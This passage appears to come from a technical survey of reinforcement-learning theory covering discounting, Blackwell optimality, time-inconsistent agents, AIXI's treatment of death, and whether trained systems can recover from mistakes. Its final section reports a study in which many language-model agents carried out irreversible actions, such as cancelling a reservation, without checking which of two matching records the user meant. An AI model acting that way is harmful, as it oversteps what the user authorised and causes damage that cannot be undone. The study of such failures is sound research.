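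A finite loss has no effect on long-run average reward. An agent that earns nothing for a billion steps and 1 at every step afterwards has an average of 1, the same as an agent that earned 1 from the start. Even an endless series of losses has no effect if their total grows more slowly than the agent's age. A permanent loss of income does lower the average. An agent behind the wrong one of the two doors averages 0 instead of 1, although its shortfall under asymptotic optimality is zero.

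### Blackwell optimality

Two policies with the same average reward may differ in what they earn along the way. In 1962 Blackwell proposed a stricter standard that takes this difference into account. A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if there is some $\gamma_0<1$ such that the policy is optimal for every discount factor between $\gamma_0$ and 1. If two routes lead to the same steady income and one also pays a single bonus of 5 points, they have the same average reward, but only the route with the bonus can be Blackwell optimal.

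*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates the classical theorem that in a finite Markov decision process, some policy that chooses its action from the current state alone is optimal for every discount factor between some threshold and 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal, and it also has the highest average reward. The discount factors from 0 up to 1 fall into finitely many intervals, with one policy optimal throughout each. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) uses the same kind of threshold for games in which one player tries to raise a total and the other tries to lower it.

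How high the discount factor $\gamma$ must be depends on the environment. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step forever, and another gives nothing for $N$ steps and then 1 at every step forever. The second is better when $\gamma^N>1/2$. For $N=10$, $\gamma$ must be above 0.933, and for $N=1{,}000$ it must be above 0.9993. A designer who doesn't know the environment therefore can't choose a discount factor that is certain to be high enough.

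*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It aims for the shortest reasoning among the policies with the highest success rate. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time after 1,000 steps, a second 90% after 500, and a third 80% after 100. Without discounting, the first two are equally good. Blackwell optimality selects the second. With a discount factor of 0.999, however, the third is best, because the discount for 400 extra steps outweighs the higher success rate. The second policy is best only if the factor exceeds about 0.9997.

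A Blackwell-optimal policy can be very hard to identify from experience. Suppose route 1 gives a bonus of 5 points, and the two routes then lead to separate sources of noisy rewards. If the two sources give exactly the same average reward, route 1 is Blackwell optimal, but if route 2's average is higher by any amount, route 2 is. An agent can narrow down the difference between the averages, but no finite amount of noisy data can show that it is zero. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) notes that the distinction disappears in bandits, where a lever is either the best or not. For processes with deterministic transitions, it cites a 2023 result that a few properties of the best policies determine whether an agent can learn a Blackwell-optimal one.

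Outside finite Markov decision processes, there may be no Blackwell-optimal policy to learn. In Hutter's button example, the best time to press moves from step 4 at $\gamma=0.9$ to about step 100 at $\gamma=0.9999$, and it keeps getting later as $\gamma$ approaches 1. No single policy is therefore optimal for all discount factors above some threshold, as Blackwell optimality requires. Blackwell's theorem doesn't apply because the reward depends on the agent's age, which can take infinitely many values.

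### Facts and preferences

How far ahead the agent should look depends partly on facts about the task. If the task lasts for a known number of steps, the agent should be given a finite lifetime, and it is right to stop exploring near the end. If the risk of interruption is known and constant, the agent should discount geometrically at the matching rate. If the risk is unknown, the discount weights should fall as a power of the agent's age. A designer who sets $\gamma$ lower than these facts suggest, only to make training stable, should still judge the trained agent by the reward that matters, as Lamont and colleagues did when they counted undiscounted points.

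For an agent that may run indefinitely, the choice depends on which guarantee the designer wants. In a finite communicating process, the designer can use average reward if early losses don't matter and Blackwell optimality if they do. Subgeometric discounting suits a designer who wants low regret in more general recoverable environments. Strong optimality in all computable environments is known to be achievable only with a bounded horizon, which means the agent gives almost no weight to what happens beyond some fixed number of steps.

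How much a later reward should count in itself is a matter of preference. In a small grid that Moghimi and colleagues describe, one target is two moves away and gives a reward of either 40 or 0, with equal probability. Another is four moves away and gives either 70 or 0, also with equal probability. An agent that discounts with $\gamma=0.8$ prefers the far target, which it values at 17.92, to the near one, which it values at 16. An agent that uses the hyperbolic weights $1/(1+t)$ prefers the near target, because it values the far one at 8.75 and the near one at 10. Both agents know the whole grid and calculate correctly, so further exploration could not show either to be wrong.

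## Changes of plan and the agent's own end

An agent can abandon its plan without learning anything new. Suppose it gives each reward the hyperbolic weight 1/(1+delay) and can have either 10 points at time 10 or 15 points at time 12. At time 0, the 15 points are worth 15/13 ≈ 1.15 and the 10 points are worth 10/11 ≈ 0.91, so the agent plans to wait for the larger reward. At time 10, it can have the 10 points immediately, while the 15 points are still two steps away and worth only 15/3 = 5, so it takes the 10. The two rewards are worth the same at time 7, and after that the agent prefers the smaller one. A geometric discounter never changes its mind about this choice, because the values of the two rewards are always in the ratio 10 to $15\gamma^2$.

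Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, analysed this problem for a person who plans consumption over time. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, cite an experiment in which many people reversed their preferences in this way. They preferred $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

Exploration is easy to put off in the same way, because the loss comes before the gain. In the bandit from earlier sections, lever A gives 0.5 points, and lever B either always gives 1 (with probability 0.3) or always gives 0. Suppose an agent uses the weights 1/(1+delay) and looks 100 steps ahead. Compared with trying B at the next step, trying it now loses an expected 0.2 points now and gains an expected 0.35 points at the next step, when the agent would already know which lever is better. The gain has a weight of 1/2,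 so trying B now is worse by 0.2 − 0.175 = 0.025. Waiting two steps looks worse than waiting one, and never trying B looks worse still. The agent therefore plans to pull A now and try B at the next step. At the next step it repeats the calculation with the same result, so it never tries B.

### Which discount functions keep an agent to its plan

Lattimore and Hutter give the agent a separate list of weights for each age, which they call a discount vector. At age $k$, the agent gives the reward at time $t$ the weight $d^k_t$ and maximises

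$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\geq k}d^k_t\,r_t\right]$$

The discounting is time-consistent if, in every environment, the plans that are best by the agent's earlier weights remain best by its later ones. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds exactly when every vector is a positive multiple of the first on the times still ahead:

$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\quad\text{for all } t\geq k$$

Multiplying all remaining weights by the same number multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so the ranking of plans stays the same. Conversely, suppose the ratio of the weights at two future times $t_1$ and $t_2$ is different at age $k$ than at age 1. Choose a reward $r_1$ at $t_1$ and a reward $r_2$ at $t_2$ so that the agent is indifferent between them at age 1. The agent is then no longer indifferent at age $k$, and a small change to one of the rewards produces a choice that it makes one way at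 age 1 and the other way at age $k$. For the ranking to stay the same, the ratio must therefore stay the same for every pair of future times.

By contrast, Skalse and Abate (2025) state in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that only exponential (geometric) discounting is consistent. The two claims are compatible because Skalse and Abate consider only weights that depend on the delay alone, so that $d^k_t=f(t-k)$ for a single function $f$. The condition above then forces $f$ to shrink by the same factor at every step. Strotz had already proved this special case.

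Weights that depend on the agent's age can follow other curves. With the power weights $t^{-2}$, a reward at time 112 counts 0.96 times as much as one at time 110, whether the agent compares them at age 1 or at age 110. Even the weights $1/(1+t)$ are consistent if $t$ always means the time since the start. In the first example, the agent would then still compare 10/11 with 15/13 at time 10 and wait. The reversal happens because the agent restarts the curve from zero at every step.

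An agent that discounts because of a constant but unknown risk of interruption is also consistent. As it survives, all remaining weights rise by the same factor, so their ratios don't change.

A fixed lifetime is also consistent, but a window that moves with the agent is not. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts only the rewards of the current step and the next. Suppose that, as in Hutter's button example, it can collect a single reward that grows with waiting and is worth $t/(t+1)$ at step $t$. At step 1 it could take 1/2, but it waits because it could get 2/3 at step 2. At step 2 it waits again for the 3/4 available at step 3, and so on, so it never collects anything, whereas a geometric discounter eventually does. Lattimore and Hutter point out that game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead, and suggest that this rarely causes problems because most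 strategic games have a different reward structure.

Small inconsistencies do little harm. Let $D(k,j)$ be the sum of the differences between the vectors of ages $k$ and $j$ over the times that lie ahead of both. If an agent plans anew at every step, its loss by the standards of its first vector is at most

$$\varepsilon+D(1,t)+\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}D(k,k+1)$$

where $t$ is the first step at which the expected value still to come is at most $\varepsilon$. Rounding errors in the weights therefore matter little. Suppose an agent discounts with $\gamma=0.99$ but ignores everything beyond the next 459 steps. The bound then comes to about 2% of the highest possible value. With a cut-off at 10 steps it gives no information.

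### Ignoring, binding or anticipating later selves

When an agent's preferences change over time, it's no longer clear which policy is best. Skalse and Abate distinguish three kinds of agent and compare them in an example where rewards are weighted by 1/(1+delay). At the door of a gym, the agent can buy a membership for 1 point or go home. If it buys one, it can then either go home or exercise, which costs 16 points and brings 30 one step later.

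At the door, the plan to buy and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, compared with 0 for going home. Once the agent is inside, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

- A *naïve* agent follows whatever plan looks best at the moment and assumes that it will stick to it. It buys the membership and then goes home, which is worth −1 at the door, less than either alternative.
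- A *resolute* agent keeps to the preferences it had at the start. It buys the membership and exercises.
- A *sophisticated* agent predicts its own later choices. It knows that it would not exercise, so it goes home without buying.

The sophisticated agent would give up some reward to restrict its later choices. In the example with 10 or 15 points, it expects to take the 10, so at time 0 it would give up as much as 1.15 − 0.91 = 0.24 points to make the smaller reward unavailable. The naïve agent would give up nothing, because it doesn't expect to take the 10.

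Under geometric discounting, the policies of all three kinds of agent are the ordinary optimal policies. Under other discount functions, Skalse and Abate prove that agents of each kind exist in every finite Markov decision process that is certain to end within a fixed number of steps. The resolute agent may need to know the time as well as its current state, because its judgement of a choice depends on how long it took to reach that state. Foresight does not always change what an agent does. Pollak showed in 1968 that people with logarithmic utility save the same amount whether they are naïve or sophisticated.

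What such an agent wants is also hard to infer from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate consider agents that usually, but not always, take the action they rate highest. Suppose an observer wants to know which policy would be best for the agent under geometric discounting with factor $\gamma$, but the agent discounts the next step by a different factor. In almost every process of this kind, whatever the agent's reward function, another one leads to the same behaviour but has a different best policy under $\gamma$. So the observer could not work out which policy to recommend, even after watching the agent indefinitely.

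### A game between selves

Strotz proposed that a person should choose the best plan among those they will be willing to carry out. In 1973 Peleg and Yaari treated each decision period as a separate player in a game. Lattimore and Hutter apply this approach to general environments. The player at step $k$ chooses only the action at that step, but judges the whole sequence of rewards by the vector $d^k$. A solution is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a policy under which no player can gain by changing its action after any history if all the others follow the policy.

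In their example, the agent at step 1 weights the rewards of steps 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it weights the rewards of steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1. At step 1, it can end the game by taking 4 points, which are worth 8. Otherwise it gets 1 point, then chooses at step 2 between 3 points immediately and 1 point followed by 3 more at step 3. Under the step 1 weights, these two options give totals of 5 and 9, including the first point. But at step 2 the agent will value the immediate 3 points at 9 and the alternative at 6, so it will take the 3 points. At step 1 it should therefore take the 4 points, since 8 is more than 5.

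Ordinary maximisation cannot reproduce this way of planning, whatever weights it uses. Suppose the tempting reward at step 2 is 1 point instead of 3. The player at step 2 now prefers to wait, so the player at step 1 should turn down the 4 points and expect 9. No single set of weights produces both this decision and the earlier one, because the 4 points and the longest route are the same in both versions. Weights that favour the longest route over the 4 points in one version also do so in the other.

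If the game has a last step, one can solve it by *backward induction*, which means working out what the last player will do, then the one before, and so on. An endless game has no last player to start from, but Lattimore and Hutter prove that a solution still exists if there are finitely many actions and observations and the expected value of everything beyond step $t$ shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. Plain hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum, so they meet the second condition only in environments where rewards become small enough over time.

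The proof cuts the game off after $n$ steps by setting all later rewards to zero, and solves each shortened game by backward induction. There are finitely many possible first actions, so infinitely many of these solutions choose the same one. Among those, infinitely many also agree on what to do at the second step after each possible history, and so on. The choices on which they agree form a policy for the endless game. If some player could gain a fixed amount by departing from this policy, it could also gain in a shortened game with a late enough cut-off, because the remaining rewards hardly matter to it. This is impossible, because no player can gain by departing from a solution of a shortened game.

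There may be more than one solution. The agent that kept waiting for $t/(t+1)$ has exactly two, one in which it would collect at every odd step and one at every even step. It gets 1/2 under the first and 2/3 under the second, both better than waiting forever. In the bandit, an agent that plans around its later selves also stops procrastinating. It will wait one or two steps, but not three, if it expects its later self to try lever B then. One solution is therefore for every third player to be ready to try B, so that the agent tries it within three steps.

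Lattimore and Hutter don't claim that an agent should always play such a solution. The agent must know all its future weights in advance, and the theory doesn't determine which solution its later selves will expect. They see this as another reason to choose consistent weights from the start.

### Experiments with changing preferences

Lamont and colleagues looked for changes of plan in an agent that knew its environment. The agent could choose between small immediate rewards and a long route to a much larger one. At each step, they compared the agent's action with the one it had planned a step earlier. Under geometric discounting, the two always matched.

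For hyperbolic discounting, they used the weights $1/(1+\kappa\times\text{delay})$ and varied $\kappa$ from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.2. They found changes of plan only at $\kappa=1.8$, where all 200 actions differed from the previous step's plan. At every step, the agent planned to take the small reward once more and then start on the long route, but it never started and collected 792 points instead of the possible 33,000.

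An agent with power weights $t^{-1.01}$ took the small reward for about 100 steps, then alternated between the two options, and finally took only the long route. It collected 15,412 points. Lamont and colleagues found no changes of plan in this case. A consistent agent can change its behaviour as it ages, as long as its earlier plan allowed for the change.

These results illustrate the theory, but they are weak evidence about when procrastination begins. Under the weights printed in the paper, starting the long route at once was the best plan in every hyperbolic and power setting tested. The agent also became more far-sighted as $\kappa$ increased, although a larger $\kappa$ should make it more impatient. The planner sampled futures only seven or ten steps deep, and its errors or settings probably influenced the results.

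Moghimi and colleagues developed a method for agents that take risk into account and discount in any way. They call an agent time-consistent if it keeps to the objective it had at the start, as a resolute agent does. An agent with hyperbolic weights can be time-consistent in this sense. The method bases those weights on the time elapsed since the start.

An agent that dislikes risk also has to remember what it has already earned, because the risk it should accept now depends on the distribution of its total reward. The method therefore adds a running total to the state. Let $d_k$ be the weight of a reward that arrives after $k$ earlier steps, measured from the start, and let $C_0$ be an initial amount. The running total is

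$$C_t=\frac{1}{d_t}\left(C_0+\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}d_k\,R_{k+1}\right)$$

If $G_t$ is the future reward discounted from time $t$, the initial amount plus the total discounted reward always equals $d_t(C_t+G_t)$. The agent can therefore judge each action by its effect on the original objective.

A risk-neutral agent in the grid prefers a nearer target with hyperbolic weights than with geometric weights, but strong risk aversion reverses this preference. A strongly risk-averse agent with geometric weights ($\gamma=0.8$) chooses a certain reward of 20, eight moves away. With hyperbolic weights, it chooses a target 12 moves away that gives either 30 or 40. Hyperbolic weights fall faster than geometric ones at first but more slowly later, so a distant and fairly safe reward keeps more of its value.

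For larger problems, Moghimi and colleagues approximate a hyperbolic curve by a weighted sum of geometric ones. This works because $1/(1+t)$ is the average of $\gamma^t$ over all $\gamma$ from 0 to 1. Curves with a low $\gamma$ shrink fastest, so a resolute agent must shift weight over time to those with a high $\gamma$. If it starts with equal weights on $\gamma=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.99$, after 10 steps the second has 99.9% of the weight. An earlier method, from 2019, kept the initial weights at every step, which restarted the hyperbolic curve each time.

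They compared the two approaches on 50 Atari games, with three training runs per game. The resolute agent did better in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18% and a mean of 40%. It also did considerably better than an agent that knew the time but still restarted the curve, so access to a clock does not explain the result. The comparison shows that restarting the curve can hurt performance in practice, but not that hyperbolic weights are a good choice for these games.

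The best kind of agent depends on whose preferences should count. If the weights express what a designer wanted at the beginning, the agent should be resolute. If they describe a person whose later wishes matter as much as earlier ones, a resolute assistant would override those later wishes, and planning around them is easier to defend. A designer who is free to choose the weights can avoid the problem by fixing them to the agent's age.

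### How AIXI's beliefs leave room for an end

Even a consistent agent may end before it carries out its plan. A designer can allow for this with a discount function, but AIXI's beliefs already include something like a probability of ending. Some of its candidate environments are programs that produce observations for a while and then run forever without producing another. AIXI has to keep these programs as candidates because an algorithm that could identify all of them would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

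The probabilities that a candidate $\nu$ assigns to the next observation and reward can therefore add up to less than 1. The shortfall is

$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t)=1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

The shortfall of AIXI's mixture is the posterior-weighted average of the candidates' shortfalls. If candidates with a total weight of 0.1 produce no observation after some action and the rest always produce one, the mixture assigns a total probability of only 0.9 to the possible observations.

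In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret this shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. The agent chooses each action only after receiving an observation, so if the next observation never comes, it never acts again. They regard this as a natural definition of death.

They show that this is equivalent to a familiar kind of trap. Any environment with a shortfall can be given an extra "death" observation, which occurs with probability equal to the shortfall and then repeats forever with reward 0. This leaves the value of every policy unchanged, because a missing future and a future of zeros both add nothing to the sum. AIXI therefore acts as if death had a reward of 0, although nobody chose that number and the agent has no explicit concept of death.

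### Why the zero point of reward matters

Adding the same constant to every reward normally makes no difference to what an agent does, but it can when the agent can die. Suppose one action leads to a reward of 0.5 at every step forever, and another kills the agent. The first has value 0.5 and the second 0, so the agent chooses to continue. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, continuing is worth −0.5 but death is still worth 0, so the agent chooses to die. If death were an ordinary state with its own reward, that reward would also fall, to −1, and the agent would still choose to continue.

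Martin and colleagues prove two results for an agent that knows its environment and can take at least one action with a nonzero value. If no reward is negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. The theorems cover ideal agents, and Martin and colleagues warn that real agents may behave differently.

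AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it estimates its risk of dying from experience. It can only learn from steps that it survives, and each of these is evidence for the safer of the environments it considers possible. Martin and colleagues prove that for as long as AIXI lives, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe, whatever the true risk. In the limit, its estimated probability of dying on the path it follows goes to zero.

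Suppose the agent initially considers two candidate environments equally likely. One is safe, the other carries a 1% risk of death at each step, and the two are otherwise identical. After surviving 500 steps, the agent gives the dangerous environment a weight of only 0.7%. If that environment is the true one, the agent had less than a 1% chance of surviving that long, but any agent that does survive will have the same false confidence that it is safe.

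This confidence need not extend to actions that the agent doesn't take. If AIXI never presses a certain button because it believes that doing so would probably kill it, it may still believe this after a million steps. With non-negative rewards, such a belief can keep it from ever finding out that the button is harmless, much as a dogmatic prior can.

### Reading the shortfall as ignorance

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* questions whether a silent program predicts death, since it may only have failed to make a prediction. On this reading, the agent knows nothing about how the missing probability is divided among the possible continuations. Its beliefs then correspond to a set of probability distributions, called a *credal set*, with one distribution for each possible division.

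The paper evaluates a plan by its expected reward under the worst distribution in this set. The formula for this is the *Choquet integral*, a form of expectation that still makes sense when probabilities do not add up to 1. For a non-negative total reward $f$ and incomplete beliefs $\nu$, it is

$$\int_0^\infty\nu(f\geq b)\,db=\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_p[f]$$

where the minimum is over all distributions $p$ in the credal set.

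If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, so each policy has the same value under both readings. The readings differ when the lowest reward is not 0, because the worst continuation changes with the lowest reward while the implicit reward for death stays at 0.

An example from the paper shows the difference. A safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction each time. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. The table compares always taking the safe action with always taking the risky one, first with these rewards and then after subtracting 1 or 3 from both. For the ignorance reading, these two rewards are the only ones possible.

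| Safe and risky reward | Death: safe | Death: risky | Ignorance: safe | Ignorance: risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| −2 and −1 | −2 | −0.33 | −2 | −1.67 |

Under the death reading, the agent switches from the safe action to the risky one when the rewards fall from 1 and 2 to 0 and 1, before any of them is negative. Under the ignorance reading, the risky action is always better by 0.33. Subtracting a constant from every reward lowers the worst continuation by the same amount as the others, so it can't change the ranking. The agent chooses the risky action here because the worst outcome it considers possible after a silence is the safe reward. If a reward of 0 were also possible in the first row, the risky action would be worth 0.67 and the agent would choose the safe one.

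The ignorance reading also has a technical advantage. Under suitable conditions on the environment and the rewards, a program can approximate the resulting values from below with increasing accuracy. Under the death reading, this is generally not possible when some rewards are negative.

The paper acknowledges that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. Another option is *Solomonoff normalisation*, which rescales the remaining predictions to add up to 1. In the example, the agent would then treat the reward of 2 as certain and value the risky action at 2. That would be reasonable if the silence is only a flaw in a predictor, but fatal if it represents a real risk.

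The choice between the readings therefore depends on whether a program that goes silent is a hypothesis about the world or a defective forecaster. *Value Under Ignorance* finds no strong argument that such silences tend to coincide with a real chance of death. If they do, the designer still has to decide how good or bad it is for the agent to end, and giving that outcome a value of 0 is only a convention. The paper generalises AIXI so that a designer can state this preference directly by assigning a utility to histories that stop as well as to those that go on forever. An agent can't settle the question from experience, because it never observes anything after its end.

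## Do systems trained today meet the assumption of recovery?

An agent cannot learn from an event that destroys it, but a language model in training rarely faces one. If an attempt fails, the training software discards it and starts another. These restarts provide the recovery that regret bounds assume. Restarting takes very few resources when the agent acts only on text or inside a simulator, but robots and deployed software agents act on things that nobody restores automatically.

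### Short tasks that start afresh

Developers teach language models to reason by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model receives a question, such as a mathematics problem, and writes out its reasoning and an answer, which a program then checks. Each action is a *token*, a word or piece of a word, and the history is the text so far. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) gives the objective as

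$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim D,\ o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\left[r(o,a)\right]$$

Here $q$ is a question and $a$ its reference answer, both from a data set $D$. The model $\pi_\theta$ writes the output $o$, and the checking program gives the reward $r$. The reward comes only at the end. Since there is no discount, a correct answer is worth the same after 100 tokens as after 10,000. (The method described earlier that discounts in order to shorten the reasoning is an exception.)

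Developers also train coding agents this way. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), the company trained codex-1, the model behind its coding agent Codex, by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks in various environments. The model learned to run tests repeatedly until they passed.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes work that treats mathematical reasoning as a tree-shaped, deterministic Markov decision process. The question is the root, each token leads to a new branch, and the final answer earns 1 or 0. No state recurs within an attempt, but the next attempt starts again at the root, so a bad attempt loses at most one point, like a bad pull in a bandit.

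In such a tree, the best policy follows from the values that actions have under a purely random policy. An action has a positive value exactly when some continuation leads to a correct answer, so always choosing such an action is enough. Restarts make the search harmless, but it can still be very long, because a random policy choosing from 50,000 tokens would produce one particular text of 100 tokens about once in $10^{470}$ attempts.

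### Whether training narrows the search

A language model explores by drawing each token at random from its predicted probabilities. In one common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If the model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts and writes eight answers, all eight fail 99.2% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from them because none scores above the average.

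*Policy entropy* measures how varied the model's choices are. It is the average of $-\ln\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})$ over the tokens the model writes. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that policy entropy often drops rapidly during training, which researchers call *entropy collapse*. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Suppose these values are in nats and every token is a choice between two options. The probability of the less likely option would then have fallen from 4.7% to 1.3%, and a solution that needs three such unlikely choices would turn up once in 440,000 attempts instead of once in 10,000.

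The decline in exploration is self-perpetuating. Training reinforces the answers that succeed, so the model samples the alternatives less often and has fewer chances to discover that one of them is better. A Bayes-optimal agent can also settle on an inferior action, but only after considering the value of another trial, which this training does not take into account.

Researchers have tried several remedies:

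- *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the collapse mainly to tokens in answers that did better than expected, and changes how much weight training gives to those tokens.
- *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) orders the questions from those whose answers vary little in meaning to those whose answers vary a lot. It also restrains changes to tokens whose entropy is already low.
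- Other methods in the survey give a bonus for rare answers, much like the count bonus for novelty.

Too much randomness can be a problem. *What Broke & Why* also records a run in which entropy exploded, and warns that a model with very high entropy explores but becomes incoherent.

### One attempt or many

A second way to measure narrowing is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability $p$, the probability for that question is $1-(1-p)^k$, and pass@k is the average over questions. Suppose a model solves one question 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Its average success on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with seven or more attempts, the untrained model has the higher pass@k, and with 100 attempts it reaches 93% while the trained model stays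 at 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) found this pattern on several mathematics benchmarks. Trained models did better with few attempts, but the models they started from overtook them with tens or hundreds. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites a count on two benchmarks in which only 0 to 1% of problems could be solved by the trained model but not by the starting model, with up to 1,024 attempts.

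More attempts also make a lucky guess more likely. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing finds it within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if the reasoning was also correct. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, on five mathematics benchmarks. The base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, so its ordinary pass@k overstated its ability.

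*AuXSpec* (2026) offers a counterexample in which guessing is less of a concern. The task was to write formal specifications for programs, and the starting model had already learned from worked examples. On about 300 problems, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved more than the starting model at every number of attempts. With 256 attempts, it solved 96.3%, against 85.7% for the starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed only one that the starting model solved.

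A theorem in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) helps to reconcile these results. It treats training as shifting weight among strategies that the model uses for many questions. Once the strategies have specialised, any shift that raises average success on a single attempt must lower success on some question. The untrained model overtakes the trained one at large $k$ if these losses fall on the hardest questions. In *AuXSpec*, the hardest questions apparently escaped these losses.

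So training by sampling mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, and sometimes enables it to do new things. The narrowing is a failure to find better answers, and it happens even though no attempt does lasting harm. Developers can even undo a collapse by restoring a saved copy of the model.

### When nobody tidies the robot's table

A robot that knocks a cup off a table may be unable to pick it up, so someone has to put it back. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to measure what happens when this help comes less often. They continued training OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, two pretrained models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Each scene held two objects and two receptacles, and the robot had 80 steps to put a named object on a named receptacle.

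| Simulator restores the scene after | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA |
|---|---|---|
| every task | 65% | 65% |
| 4 tasks | 37% | 25% |
| 32 tasks | 0% | 2% |

The percentages are success rates in tests that began from a fresh scene, so they reflect what the robots had learned and not the clutter they had made.

Part of the problem was the arm's starting position, which was easy to fix. The models had learned from demonstrations that begin with the arm in a fixed position, and moving it back there automatically between tasks raised SpatialVLA's success by 25 percentage points at the 4-task interval and by 10 at the 32-task interval. The rest of the problem came mostly from objects drifting out of reach, after which every attempt failed and gave no reward to learn from. Suppose each task has a 10% chance of putting an object out of reach until the next restoration. Then 86% of tasks begin in a usable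 scene if the scene is restored after every 4 tasks, but only 30% do if it is restored after every 32.

Wu and colleagues then added a rule that restored the scene whenever an object had fallen or lay out of reach. At the 32-task interval, this raised SpatialVLA's success from 14% to 64%. It also made the best use of a fixed budget of 1,000 resets. Training the robot to move objects back did not help, because this was as hard to learn as the original task and the robot could still lose objects while practising. However, robots trained with a reset only after every 4 tasks coped better with unfamiliar layouts and sequences of tasks than robots trained with constant resets.

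These results leave open how much harm comes from lost objects and how much from a harder task. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) separates the two. In one test, a simulated arm moved objects to targets ever closer to the edge of a table. Without resets, the share of runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 0.10 to 0.95. The share was zero with regular resets, and also zero in a version of the task with a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table just as often in that version, so the shelf helped by making the same mistake recoverable, not by making the robot more careful.

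In a navigation task with a trap, methods designed for learning without resets did no better. One of them, Leave No Trace, learns a second policy for returning to the start. At the hardest setting, it ended up stuck in nearly every run, but it never did in a twin task whose trap the agent could escape. MoReFree, which plans with a learned model, fell into the trap while exploring, but its final policy crossed fast enough to avoid getting stuck. It learned this over many simulated lives, which a single real robot would not have.

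Some real robots can recover without human help. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) describes a project by Gupta and colleagues in which a robotic hand trained for over 60 hours without human resets, because its tasks were chosen to undo one another. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a software agent directs the robot to restore the scene after each attempt. Both depend on a setting in which recovery is possible.

The learner must also account for the time recovery takes. *ReBound* (2026), a method for fast driving, discounts the value of a collision by the actual recovery time. Learners that ignored this time overestimated the value of collisions and trained unstably. Over long runs, a network may also lose its ability to adapt, as some did in Lewandowski and colleagues' experiment, and restoring the environment does not bring that ability back.

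### How often software agents take steps they can't undo

A language-model agent can cancel a booking, delete a folder or change an account through software tools. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 16 kinds of request for an irreversible action, such as cancelling a named person's flight reservation. When two records fitted the request equally well, the agent should have asked which one the user meant. They varied what the search tool showed and ran each agent 80 times in each condition. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent took the irreversible action.

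| Matching records and what the search shows | 36 earlier agents, average | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One exists and appears | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two exist, only the first appears | 79% | 93–100% |
| The same, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two exist, the first appears with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two exist and both appear | 20% | 0% |

When the search reported two records, the newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) always opened the second one and then never acted. Most earlier agents did not open it, although doing so took only one call. When a sentence in the instructions limited agents to what the user had authorised, the share of earlier agents' runs that ended in action despite a reported count of two fell from 54% to 9%, but these agents also acted less often when only one record existed.

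The second row shows a limit that better models can't remove. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent may look up is the same in a world with one record and a world with two, the agent is equally likely in both worlds to act before asking a question. The two doors pose the same problem, and the solution is again to ask someone who knows.

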